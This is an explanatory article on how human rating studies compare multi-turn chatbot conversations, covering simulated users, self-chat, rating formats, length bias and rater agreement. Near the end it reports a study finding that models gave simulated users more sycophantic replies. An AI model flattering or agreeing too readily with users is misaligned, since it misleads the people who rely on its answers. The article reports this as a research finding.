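# Human rating studies that compare conversations generated by language models

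## What a conversation rating study measures

A conversation rating study compares language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by having people, called raters, judge conversations the models have held. Some raters talk to the models and others read finished conversations, and they then give scores or pick the better one. AI companies run these studies to find out whether a new model is better than the old one or a competitor's. Academic researchers also use them to check automatic scoring methods against human opinion. The date of each experiment matters because several of those behind the method took place from 2019 to 2022, when chatbots were far weaker than today's.

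### Why people judge whole conversations

The simplest test of a chatbot, sending it one message and looking at the one reply, misses problems that appear only over a longer conversation. A model that gives sensible advice in its third reply may repeat or contradict it in its seventh, or ask for a name that the user has already typed. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about a test that was then common, in which a rater reads a fixed conversation and picks the better of two possible next messages. Such a rater will never catch a model that repeats itself. The earlier messages also come from a human, so the model never has to continue from its own previous replies, including any mistakes.

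Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that differences between models grew as a conversation went on. Their crowd workers chatted with a bot and, at each step, chose between replies from two different models. The model that the researchers expected to win was close to even in the first turn or two and then usually pulled ahead. Against a model one-thirtieth its size, it did very badly on the first reply, apparently because the smaller model said "Hi" or "Hello" more often. A test of first replies alone would have wrongly ranked the smaller model higher.

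Today's models are much better at conversation, but their ability over several turns is still distinct from their general ability. *TurnWise* (2026) isolates it by comparing a model's replies in longer conversations with the same model's replies to equivalent one-message prompts. If the conversational replies win less than half the time, the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would predict.

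Rating studies ask people to judge conversations because a message can have many good replies. Roller and colleagues give the example of "What are you doing tonight?", to which two good answers may share hardly a word. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference answer written in advance, so a good reply scores low if it is phrased differently. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025), which deals with chatbots for software engineers, shows an incorrect answer with a high BLEU score beside a correct one with a low score. The problem gets worse over a conversation, since each reply changes what the user says next and the reference soon stops applying.

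Language models can now also judge conversations without a reference answer, but researchers still need people to test whether the models judge well. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) used two model judges to rate user satisfaction, then had human raters compare 175 pairs of dialogues as a check.

### The parts of a study

Suppose a team wants to know which of three models, A, B and C, is the most helpful in conversation. It writes 40 scenarios. A scenario is the situation, persona and goal from which one conversation with each model starts: for instance, an impatient tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, and who wants a letter to send tonight. A simulated user, meaning a language model instructed to play the human side, takes the part of the tenant and talks to A, then starts afresh with B, then with C. (Some studies do without a user altogether and let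 one model play both speakers, which is known as self-chat.)

Each conversation runs for eight exchanges, each consisting of one message from the user and one reply. A turn is a single message by either speaker, so each conversation has sixteen turns. A transcript is the full text of a finished conversation, as a rater sees it. Forty scenarios and three models give 120 transcripts.

Raters see the three transcripts of each scenario together on one screen, called a page. The team removes the models' names (blinding) so that raters can't favour a brand they like, and puts the transcripts in random order (shuffling) so that the same model doesn't always come first. Under each transcript, raters score how helpful the assistant was from 1 to 5. A score like this, on a short ordered scale for one stated quality, is called a Likert rating.

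Three raters see each scenario, so the study ends with 120 completed pages. There are also 120 transcripts, but the numbers match only because the study happens to have three models and three raters. Each completed page has three scores, which makes 360 scores in total, or 120 for each model.

*LearnLM* (2024), Google's report on a model for tutoring, describes a real study with the same parts, except that people played the user. Teachers and other education experts played the student in 49 scenarios, each once with LearnLM and once with a rival system, for at least ten turns. The order was random and the systems were unlabelled. About three experts from a second group then read each pair of transcripts and answered questions such as which tutor had tutored better. The study produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments. The report explains that it used scenarios because people chatting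 freely tend to meander, which makes their conversations hard to compare.

### The basic design choices

In the three-model study, raters judge whole conversations, see several models together, and read conversations they did not take part in. The study could instead have had raters judge parts of conversations, see one model at a time, or hold the conversations themselves. These three choices can be combined in any way, so there are eight basic designs.

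Rating each turn is easier for the rater than rating a whole conversation. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), an earlier report from Google's tutoring project, adds that less expert raters can do it, but that some qualities of a tutor don't show in a single message. A score for the whole conversation captures the overall experience, but *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out that it doesn't show which reply satisfied or annoyed the user. If B averages 2.9, the team knows that something went wrong in the eight replies, but not in which one.

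A rater who sees one model at a time has to decide what a 4 means without another transcript for comparison. Showing transcripts together provides that comparison, but it requires more reading, and a transcript's position on the page may sway the rater's judgment. Raters who see the models together can still score each transcript, as they do in the three-model study. That study could equally have used a side-by-side choice, in which raters judge which transcript is better.

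Whether raters take part in a conversation or read it afterwards is partly a practical choice. A team can reuse finished transcripts, comparing last year's conversations with those of a new model without collecting them again. Large groups of strangers can also do the reading. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024) gave pairs of long conversations to 215 raters recruited online, with a comprehension question on each conversation to check that they had read it. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, recruited 124 crowd workers to score 200 transcripts of people recommending films. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters judged possible continuations at every turn of conversations between other people.

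The table gives one example of each design.

| What the rater judges | The rater's own conversation | Someone else's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn, one model | Smith and colleagues: a crowd worker chats with a bot and marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting | *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*: teachers go through a learner's chat and judge each of the tutor's messages |
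| Each turn, side by side | Smith and colleagues: the worker picks one of two replies, and the chat continues from it | *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*: raters compare a person's actual next message with a model's, without knowing which is which |
| Whole conversation, one at a time | Smith and colleagues: the worker scores the bot from 1 to 5 at the end | Müller and colleagues: raters score a transcript on 18 qualities |
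| Whole conversation, side by side | *LearnLM*: the role-player talks to two tutors, then compares them | *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*: raters read two conversations and say which they prefer |

Results can also depend on whether raters take part in the conversations or only read them. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) had 189 educators play students in conversations with models and say which model had better helped them reach their learning goal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first with ChatGPT-4o. When 206 experts read the same conversations and judged which tutor had better helped the student, Gemini came out clearly ahead. Google was testing its own product, but neither group knew which model was which, and Google's explanation that what a student enjoys in the moment is often poor teaching is believable. One educator wrote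 of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good as a tutor.

### Agreement, sensitivity and validity

Researchers can't observe helpfulness directly, so they have to turn it into something a rater can answer, such as a question with a scale from 1 to 5. The answers may not reflect how helpful the conversation was. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots built for practical tasks and found that few authors defined the quality they were measuring. Those who did gave different, and sometimes incompatible, definitions of the same word.

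The agreement, sensitivity and validity of a rating method are easy to confuse. Agreement is how closely different raters' judgments of the same item match. Sensitivity is how well the method detects a difference between models with a given amount of rating work. Validity is how well a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure.

Low sensitivity is the most familiar problem, because a study that finds no clear difference looks like a failure. In one study in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, 27 learners rated one AI tutor and 33 rated another on seven questions. The first tutor scored higher on most of them, but the difference was statistically significant (too large to be easily explained by chance) on only one. The tutors may well have differed on the others, but 60 learners were too few to tell.

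A study with low validity can still have high agreement and sensitivity. Suppose that B writes replies twice as long as those of A and C, with the same advice spread over more paragraphs. On nearly every page, all three raters give B a 4 and the other two a 3. Agreement is excellent, and the method is sensitive, since the gap is clear after a dozen pages. But the raters have rewarded length, and the tenant who wanted a letter tonight would have been better off with A. Adding more raters would narrow the error bars but wouldn't correct the preference for length.

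Smith and colleagues compared two copies of one chatbot that were identical except that one had to write at least 20 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words) per reply. Raters who read whole conversations side by side favoured the wordier copy 77 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the question. The preference was far weaker when raters judged each bot separately. The longer replies may really have been better, since chatbots in 2022 were terse and the raters' explanations often contained words like "information" and "detailed".

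Scoring the same answers on a second measure can show what the raters were rewarding. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,804 blinded choices from more than 736 clinicians, who picked the better of two answers to a medical question and also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0 percent of its ratings, compared with 6.8 percent for Llama 3.3, which was near the bottom of the preference ranking. A hospital that chose its model by preference alone would have had little warning of these failing scores. The models did not all face the same cases, so the figures can't be used to rank them by safety. The clinicians also judged single answers, and a conversation might have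 exposed the weak ones sooner.

Length still affects ratings of newer chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that adjusting for length and formatting changed the order of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between unlabelled models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar adjustments to a ranking built on users' choices. But *LearnLM* found no clear relationship between length and perceived quality, perhaps because its raters were experts answering detailed questions about teaching.

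Even when length isn't a factor, raters can agree with one another without measuring what they are meant to measure. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs whose users could rate their own conversations from 1 to 5. Three raters then read 100 of the transcripts and tried to score them as the user would have. With scores reduced to positive or negative, the raters matched one another 80 percent of the time but matched the users only 61 percent of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 among the raters and 0.22 between the raters and the users. The raters were also stricter, averaging 2.7 where the users averaged 3.4. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found the same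 mismatch for emotions, with outsiders often misjudging what a speaker felt. Agreement among outside raters is therefore weak evidence of whether users were satisfied, though such raters may be better than users at judging whether a tutor taught well, which was the question in Google's study.

Asking about more qualities doesn't guarantee more information either. In the study by Müller and colleagues, raters scored each transcript on accuracy, trust, satisfaction and fifteen other qualities. Many of the scores rose and fell together, perhaps because the raters' overall impression of a transcript influenced them all, which psychologists call a halo effect. If the team comparing A, B and C added a question about trust to each page, the trust scores might just repeat the helpfulness scores.

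## Where the conversations come from and what a fixed simulated user controls

Ratings of A, B and C are comparable only if their conversations are comparable. If A talked to patient tenants and B to irritable ones, raters might prefer A's transcripts mainly because of the tenants. Researchers get transcripts from six main sources, which differ in how much of the user's side stays the same across models and how closely it resembles what real people write.

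| Source | What stays the same for every model | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live users of a product | Nothing about any one user, though random assignment evens out large groups | Control over topics and goals, and the chance to repeat the test |
| People playing a persona | The persona and the goal | Real stakes, a good deal of money, and consistency between players |
| Stored logs | The finished transcripts, which anyone can rate again | Every model that is not in the logs |
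| Self-chat | The starting instructions | A separate user who wants something |
| A simulated user | The scenario, the instructions and the model that plays the user | Some of the friction and variety of real users |
| A fixed list of user messages | Every word the user writes | Any connection between the user's messages and the replies |

### People as users

Live users are the most realistic source of conversations. But Balog and Zhai (2024) point out in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that researchers can't control who asks for what or repeat the test on a later system, and that a bad experimental system annoys real customers. Recruiting people to play a role restores some control, as in Google's tutoring study. However, someone who has played the same role twice, such as a tenant, knows what to ask for when playing it again, so each new round of models needs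 new people.

People playing the same part also get different results. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine models, about maths problems or documents the workers wanted to write. In 186 pairs of document conversations, two workers had the same model and the same topic. They rated the interaction differently in 78.5 percent of these pairs, and by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9 percent. Some of this is a difference in how strictly people score, but strictness can't explain the maths results, where one worker reached the right answer and the other didn't in 12 of 34 such pairs.

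Cost is the other problem. A maths conversation in that study cost $5.33 with a person and about nine cents with a simulated user.

Stored logs require no new data collection, and public collections such as WildChat contain huge numbers of real conversations. These logs are useful for learning how people write to chatbots but much less useful for comparing models, because they don't include new models and because different people brought different problems to the older ones.

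### Self-chat

Before simulated users became common, researchers could save money by having a model talk to itself instead of to people. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) tested whether these self-chats gave the same results as conversations with people. Crowd workers read two conversations side by side and chose the more engaging speaker. They compared seven chatbots this way, first using conversations between the chatbots and people, then using self-chats.

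Six of the seven chatbots finished in the same order both times. The exception was a model from Hugging Face, which came fourth in conversations with people and last in self-chat. Against a simple baseline chatbot, it won 55 percent of comparisons in conversations with people but only 26 percent in self-chat. Its self-chats quickly degenerated into unnatural text, but its conversations with people did not. A person who gets an odd reply can change the subject, whereas in self-chat the odd reply goes back into the model that produced it.

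Self-chat was also the more sensitive method. Of nine pairs of chatbots for which earlier papers had published scores, self-chat found a significant difference in all nine, and conversations with people did so in three. However, the Hugging Face result suggests that some of this sensitivity may be to faults that users would never meet. Li and colleagues recommended self-chat only for early experiments, which seems right.

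Self-chat can go wrong with newer models too. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which two copies of its model Claude drifted into mystical talk within tens of turns. Self-chat also has a more basic flaw for a practical assistant, because a user normally knows or wants something that the assistant has to find out. Dou and colleagues point out that if the assistant already had this information, it could finish the task without a conversation.

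### Fixing a simulated user

A simulated user costs little more than self-chat, and every model gets the same partner. To keep that partner the same, the team has to fix at least eight settings before the first conversation and write them down: the model version, prompt, persona, goal, opening message, sampling settings, number of turns and stopping rule.

Changing the version of the model that plays the user can change an assistant's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays a customer and an assistant has to sort out the customer's order or booking. They kept the assistant the same and changed only the model playing the customer. Over 115 shopping tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that tested an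 older assistant with the first customer and a newer one with the second could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant. Versions can also become unavailable. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic had retired it. A team that needs to repeat a study years later is safer with a model whose files it can keep.

The prompt tells the model to act as a user, which goes against its training as an assistant. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models kept to the role better when the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels in the chat history. The swap didn't work for Google's Gemma 3, which also began every message with "Okay", so the researchers set up a rule to delete it. Details like these change what the assistant reads, so they belong in the record along with the prompt.

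The persona and goal define who the user is and what they want. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing customer-service assistants, adds the information the user has. If the scenario omits the amount of the deposit, the model playing the tenant may invent 900 euros for A and 2,000 for B. The prompt should also specify when to reveal the facts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers tended to give complete information at the start, which real customers did not.

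The team can write the opening message itself and send it to every model. Raters can then compare the first replies directly, because they all answer the same text. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding assistants based on recorded sessions with programmers, opens each conversation with the real programmer's first request.

Sampling settings control how random each message is. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random. The main setting is temperature. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word, which makes runs more alike, though hosted models can still give different outputs for the same input. Some models have a fixed temperature. Dou and colleagues ran most of the assistants they tested at 0 but had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models at 1.

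The stopping rule affects how many turns a conversation has. Liu and colleagues required each simulated user to write at least four messages before it could end the conversation, and stopped every conversation after the tenth. In the study of tenants, all conversations run for eight exchanges, so raters read a similar number of turns for each model. The disadvantage is that if A produces a good letter in its second reply, the tenant has to fill six more exchanges with thanks and small requests. Letting the tenant leave when satisfied is more natural, but then a short transcript could mean either that the model did the job quickly or that the user was too easily pleased.

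### Why the conversations still diverge

Suppose the team has fixed all eight settings, and the tenant opens with "landlord kept my deposit, need a letter I can send tonight".

A replies with a finished letter that threatens court action, and the tenant answers, "good but take out the court bit, I still need a reference from him". B asks for the amount, the moving-out date and the landlord's reason for keeping the money, and the tenant answers, "1150, left on the 3rd, says I broke the oven. can you just write it". C explains the law on deposits in six paragraphs and offers to draft something, and the tenant answers, "yes obviously".

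The simulated user is the same impatient tenant in all three conversations, with the same landlord and the same oven. But after the opening message the conversations share almost no words, and they will diverge further. A now has a letter to revise, B has the facts it needs, and C still has neither.

Dou and colleagues put this into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

uₜ ~ π(I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

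Here uₜ is the user's message in exchange t, and ~ means "is drawn at random from". The symbol π stands for the model playing the user, I for what the user knows and wants, S for the user's way of writing, and Hₜ₋₁ for the conversation so far. The team can fix π, I and S, but not Hₜ₋₁, because it includes the replies of the model being tested. A fixed simulated user is therefore a fixed rule for producing messages, and the messages change with the replies.

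A team could fix the words as well by sending every model the same list of messages. Dou and colleagues argue that messages written in advance, as in MT-Bench (a well-known set of two-part questions) and its successors, make conversations shallow and unnatural. In a longer conversation, the messages can stop making sense. If the list comes from A's conversation, B asks for the amount of the deposit and gets the answer "good but take out the court bit" before it has written a letter. Raters may then mark B down for confusion that the study created. Replaying messages is reasonable only when each one fits any likely reply, as a request to translate the last answer into French would.

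For *SWE-Together*, Wu and colleagues built 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions of programmers working with AI assistants. They worked out from each session what the programmer had wanted and what had prompted each follow-up message. After every reply from a new assistant, a simulated programmer speaks if a similar situation has come up and otherwise stays silent. They didn't replay the original follow-ups word for word because a new assistant might make different mistakes or none.

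They also checked whether the seven assistants had received similar requests. Their score gives 70 percent of the weight to how fully the simulated programmer conveyed the original requests and 30 percent to whether it kept to them. Six assistants scored between 0.70 and 0.72 and the seventh scored 0.68, so they received nearly the same requests, though incomplete ones. A study of ordinary conversations could make a similar check by listing the facts and demands in each scenario and counting how many each model was told.

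Conversations also differ by chance. Even with the same model and scenario, a second run can go differently, because a slightly different second message leads to a different reply. Wu and colleagues ran every task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63 percent of runs but in both runs on only 52 percent of tasks, so on about 22 percent of tasks it succeeded once and failed once. For GLM-5.1, the same calculation gives about 34 percent, and on those tasks the result of a single run would have depended on chance.

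These are coding tasks with a pass mark, but there is little reason to expect conversations about deposits to be more stable. The team should run each scenario several times with each model. Three runs would turn the 120 transcripts into 360, though three runs of one scenario provide less statistical information than three different scenarios. If raters can't read them all, the team should choose runs at random, because picking the most typical-looking ones by hand would let its expectations influence the results.

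### How simulated users differ from people

A fixed simulated user is consistent but not necessarily realistic. Liu and colleagues took about 1,000 real conversations from public logs, covering 16 subjects from cybersecurity to songwriting, and summarised what each user was trying to do. Seven simulated users then pursued the same goals in conversations with GPT-4o-mini. Six were general-purpose models given a prompt, and the seventh was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

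Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the models prompted to simulate them wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users were also easier to satisfy, praised the assistant far more, and disclosed more about their relationships, past and plans. Real users often leave out something the assistant needs and complain when the answer is wrong, so an assistant that does well with these simulated users may struggle with real ones.

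More detailed personas made the problem worse. When the researchers replaced "a human user" with a persona written for the scenario, GPT-5.2 went from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation, and its disclosures became less like those of real users. UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, although some of the test conversations came from a collection used to train it. Every simulated user talked to the same assistant, and the study didn't compare how well that assistant performed with simulated and real users. The study therefore shows that simulated users are easier to deal with, but not how much that would raise a rating.

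Zhou and colleagues measured how simulating the user affects results. They had 451 people play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulated customers facing the same assistant. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers. When it made a mistake, simulated customers tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings. The overall scores GPT-5.1 gave as a customer, for example, were too high by 18 percent of the scale. The researchers combined behaviour, results and ratings into a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers.

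The errors go in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues sorted shopping tasks by how often an assistant had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then gave the tasks to people. The assistant succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time. Some of this discrepancy is to be expected, since five runs are too few to sort tasks accurately.

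More worryingly, the assistant succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4 percent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A study with only one simulated customer would have missed this difference.

Prompted models probably behave like this because they are trained to be assistants and keep writing like assistants when told to be users. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model judge scored messages from 1 to 5 for how much they resembled a user's writing. The 998 real user messages averaged 4.07, and model-written versions of them averaged 2.94. Training a model on real users' messages helps, and it also makes the assistant's task harder. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants did substantially worse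 with a simulated user trained this way than with an ordinary assistant model playing the user.

### Whether simulated users rank models as people do

A user who is too easy on every model might still leave the models in the right order. Balog and Zhai argue that a simulated user can be useful without being perfect, because comparing systems demands less than measuring how much good each one does. The order changes only if some models gain more than others from an easy user. For example, B asks for the facts before it writes, so it loses that advantage if the tenant volunteers everything in the first message.

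In *SimulatorArena*, Dou and colleagues test the ranking directly. They had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks with the same nine models and rate the results. They averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of model and maths difficulty level or document type. They then compared the order of the groups with the order from people's ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. With a profile of the user, covering habits such as message length and how the person gives feedback, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

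This is encouraging, but the figures make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulation was meant to match, and a team with a new scenario has no such conversation. (It can borrow profiles from other people's chats, as Dou and colleagues did when they later tested 18 assistants.) Second, in the document task, people gave all the models similar ratings except for two weak ones, both from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. If two lists agreed only in putting those models' six groups at the bottom, and had the other 21 in random order, the correlation would still average about 0.5. Much of the agreement may therefore come from identifying the two worst models, which is easier than ranking the rest.

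Good models are harder to tell apart. When Dou and colleagues tested the 18 assistants on the document task, 17 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and the other, a Phi-3 model, was rated lower.

The profiles in *SimulatorArena* helped, while the detailed personas of Liu and colleagues made simulated users less realistic, probably because they contained different kinds of information. The profiles recorded how a real person had behaved in a conversation, including their grammar and message length. The personas were short invented descriptions, such as an adult who has just learned that they have diabetes, and the models wrote about them at length. For the deposit scenario, "writes under 15 words and doesn't say thank you" is likely to be more useful than a paragraph about the tenant's job.

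*PRISM-X*, a larger test with a different weakness, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which, then rank them. GPT-4o simulated each person, using their age, background and stated values, and held and ranked its own conversations with the same four models. Overall, the simulated users put the models in the same order as the people did, and the models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.98 between the two groups.

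But a correlation across four models is weak evidence. People and twins also favoured longer replies to about the same degree, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared preference for length.

The twins were poor at predicting individual choices. A twin picked the same favourite as its person 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When GPT-4o read the person's own conversations instead of holding new ones, the figure rose to 40.1 percent. People's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 percent of the time. One reason the twins did poorly was that they strongly preferred whichever model came first in the list, ranking it top in 44.9 percent of trials and the last one in only 7.2 percent. Because the order was random, this preference didn't favour any model overall, which helps explain how the twins still got the general order right.

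For a study with human raters, the most important finding in *PRISM-X* may be that models replied differently to simulated users than to people. On ten-point scales, their replies to simulated users were 1.25 points more opinionated, 0.85 more specific and 0.41 more sycophantic (flattering, or too quick to agree). Human raters can't correct for this, because they see only the replies that the simulated user drew out. When they chose their own topics, the simulated users favored universal basic income and remote work, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Written scenarios largely avoid this difference in topics.

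A quick but limited way to check a simulated user is to show people transcripts and ask which user is real. Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of coding sessions, one with the real programmer and one with a simulated one. The annotators picked the simulated programmer as the real one in 46 percent of 312 judgments, which is not reliably different from the 50 percent expected from guessing. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to pass as a particular user. People who had seen the user's earlier messages compared single chat replies, and picked the model's reply over the user's real one 57 percent of the time.

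Neither result shows that the simulated user would rank models as people do. A simulated user can sound completely natural and still accept a letter that a real tenant would send back. *SWE-Together* has no ranking of the seven assistants by real programmers to compare with its own. Its simulated programmer corrected weaker assistants more often, as one would hope, but a simulated programmer that was too lenient with all of them might do the same.

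The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a simulated customer's human-like writing style is a poor guide to how closely the assistant's success rates will match those with people. Of the 16 simulated customers in their main results, Qwen3-235B wrote most like people, scoring 60.8 out of 100 for style, while GPT-4o scored 31.5. Yet the assistant's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 11.7 percentage points with Qwen and 9.6 with GPT-4o, a gap within the margin of error. Realism in one setting doesn't always carry over to another either. UserLM, the most realistic user in the general conversations of Liu and colleagues, scored 62.0 on the similarity index for customer service, below 11 of the 12 general-purpose models in the main results.

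These tests also differ from the study of A, B and C, where the simulated user only writes messages and people do the rating. When a language model stood in for people in *SimulatorArena* and *PRISM-X*, it both wrote the messages and rated the conversations, so either task could have caused a wrong ranking. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that specially trained simulated users predicted the human ratings in *SimulatorArena* better than prompted ones did. But they made those predictions by reading conversations that people had held, so the result is evidence of how well they judge conversations and tells us little about the messages they would write. Li and colleagues (2019) came closest to the right experiment by having people rate both human and simulated conversations, but the simulated ones were self-chat.

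Researchers still disagree about how to measure the quality of a simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes training an assistant with the simulated user and then measuring how well the assistant does with people. That is too much work for most rating studies, but one of the paper's findings suggests an easier check. The gap between assistants that appeared with real people also appeared with simulated users the assistants hadn't trained with. A team comparing A, B and C could repeat some scenarios with a different model playing the tenant, and a few more with people playing the tenant, and have raters judge those transcripts too. If A leads with one simulated tenant and B leads with another, the ranking depends on the simulated user, and adding raters won't resolve the difference.

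## Likert ratings, side-by-side choices and behaviour labels

Once the transcripts are finished, researchers can ask raters to give a score from 1 to 5, pick the better of two transcripts, rank several, or check every reply for particular faults. The choice of format can change which model appears to win.

### What each format assumes

Averaging Likert ratings assumes that the steps are equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5. It also assumes that raters mean roughly the same thing by each number, and they often don't. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the strictest rater's average score was 2.30 and the most generous rater's was 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 10 percent of the time, and another did so 81 percent of the time.

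A strict rater does little harm if everyone rates every model, because strictness lowers all the averages together, but it can bias the comparison when different people rate different models. Smith and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowd workers were available, so they collected ratings of all four of their chatbots at the same time.

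In magnitude estimation, raters can give any number instead of choosing a point on a fixed scale. The rater sees a reference reply scored at, for example, 100, and gives 200 to a reply that seems twice as good. This relies on the strong assumption that people can judge ratios of quality. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested the method on replies from three chatbots in 50 conversations. One group of 40 crowd workers gave Likert ratings, another ranked the replies from best to worst, and two more used magnitude estimation. Workers were most consistent with one another when they used magnitude estimation and the reference score was always 100. For coherence (whether the reply fits the conversation), their consistency was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for Likert ratings and 0.80 for ranking.

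However, workers using magnitude estimation seem to have stopped distinguishing readability from coherence. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 for Likert ratings. A reply can be readable but irrelevant to the question, so the workers were probably giving much the same number twice, perhaps because the reference value pulled both scores towards it. This overlap and the extra time needed (about 43 minutes, ten more than the Likert ratings) make magnitude estimation hard to recommend for comparing A, B and C.

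A side-by-side choice is easier for the rater than a Likert rating, and it doesn't matter how strict the rater is. But a choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either transcript is any good. Suppose model B writes a slightly better letter than model A in six of ten scenarios, and a rater would give B a 4 and A a 3 each time. In the other four, B invents a law and would get a 1, while A would get a 5. B wins 60 percent of the choices, but its average rating is 2.8 and A's is 3.8. Some studies reduce this problem by letting raters answer "much better" or "slightly better".

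Ranking several transcripts yields more comparisons from the same amount of reading. If a rater ranks A, B and C in that order, the ranking gives the results of three pairings, and a ranking of four transcripts gives six. However, the rater has to keep all the transcripts in mind, and the ranks look evenly spaced even if A and B are nearly identical and C is much worse.

Picking only the best reply is quicker. In *FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a person chats with several unlabelled chatbots at once and chooses the best reply each turn. Every chatbot then continues from that reply. The number of turns each chatbot wins determines its rank in that conversation, and TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, combines the ranks from many conversations. With five English-language chatbots and five Chinese ones, this produced the same order as scores from a separate group of people.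 But five chatbots are few, and the English ones ranged from 90 million to 11 billion parameters, which should make them fairly easy to rank. Because the chatbots share a conversation, each one also often continues from another's reply, so people have less chance to see whether it repeats or contradicts itself.

With behaviour labels, raters answer yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it ignored the user or contradicted an earlier reply. A model's score is the share of its replies that show the behaviour. The labels show where a conversation went wrong. The method depends on the list including the behaviours that matter, and a team still has to decide how much each one matters, such as whether two contradictions are worse than one made-up law.

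### Rating transcripts that share a page

The three-model study uses a mixed format in which raters see three transcripts on one page and give each a separate Likert rating. Raters can compare the transcripts and still give all three a 2. The drawback is that each score depends partly on the other two transcripts. A decent transcript may get a 5 next to two bad ones but a 3 next to two excellent ones.

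Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, had crowd workers chat live with chatbots based on GPT-2, an early language model. The workers marked every reply they found appropriate, with no limit on how many they could mark. They marked one chatbot's replies 87 percent of the time when each reply appeared alone, 54 to 58 percent when it appeared with one other reply, and 32 to 37 percent when it appeared with three others.

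The 87 percent may be too high. The researchers removed workers who clicked in a fixed pattern, but they couldn't tell a careless worker from a satisfied one when there was only one reply to approve. That problem doesn't affect the drop between two replies and four.

In the three-model study, A's average of 3.4 depends on its being rated alongside B and C. If the team replaced C with a weaker model, A's average might rise to 3.8 even though its transcripts hadn't changed. A and B can still be compared fairly within the study because they appear together on every page, but to compare A with a new model in a later study, the team would have to have A rated again alongside the new model. In a larger study with six models and three to a page, each model should also appear with each of the others equally often.

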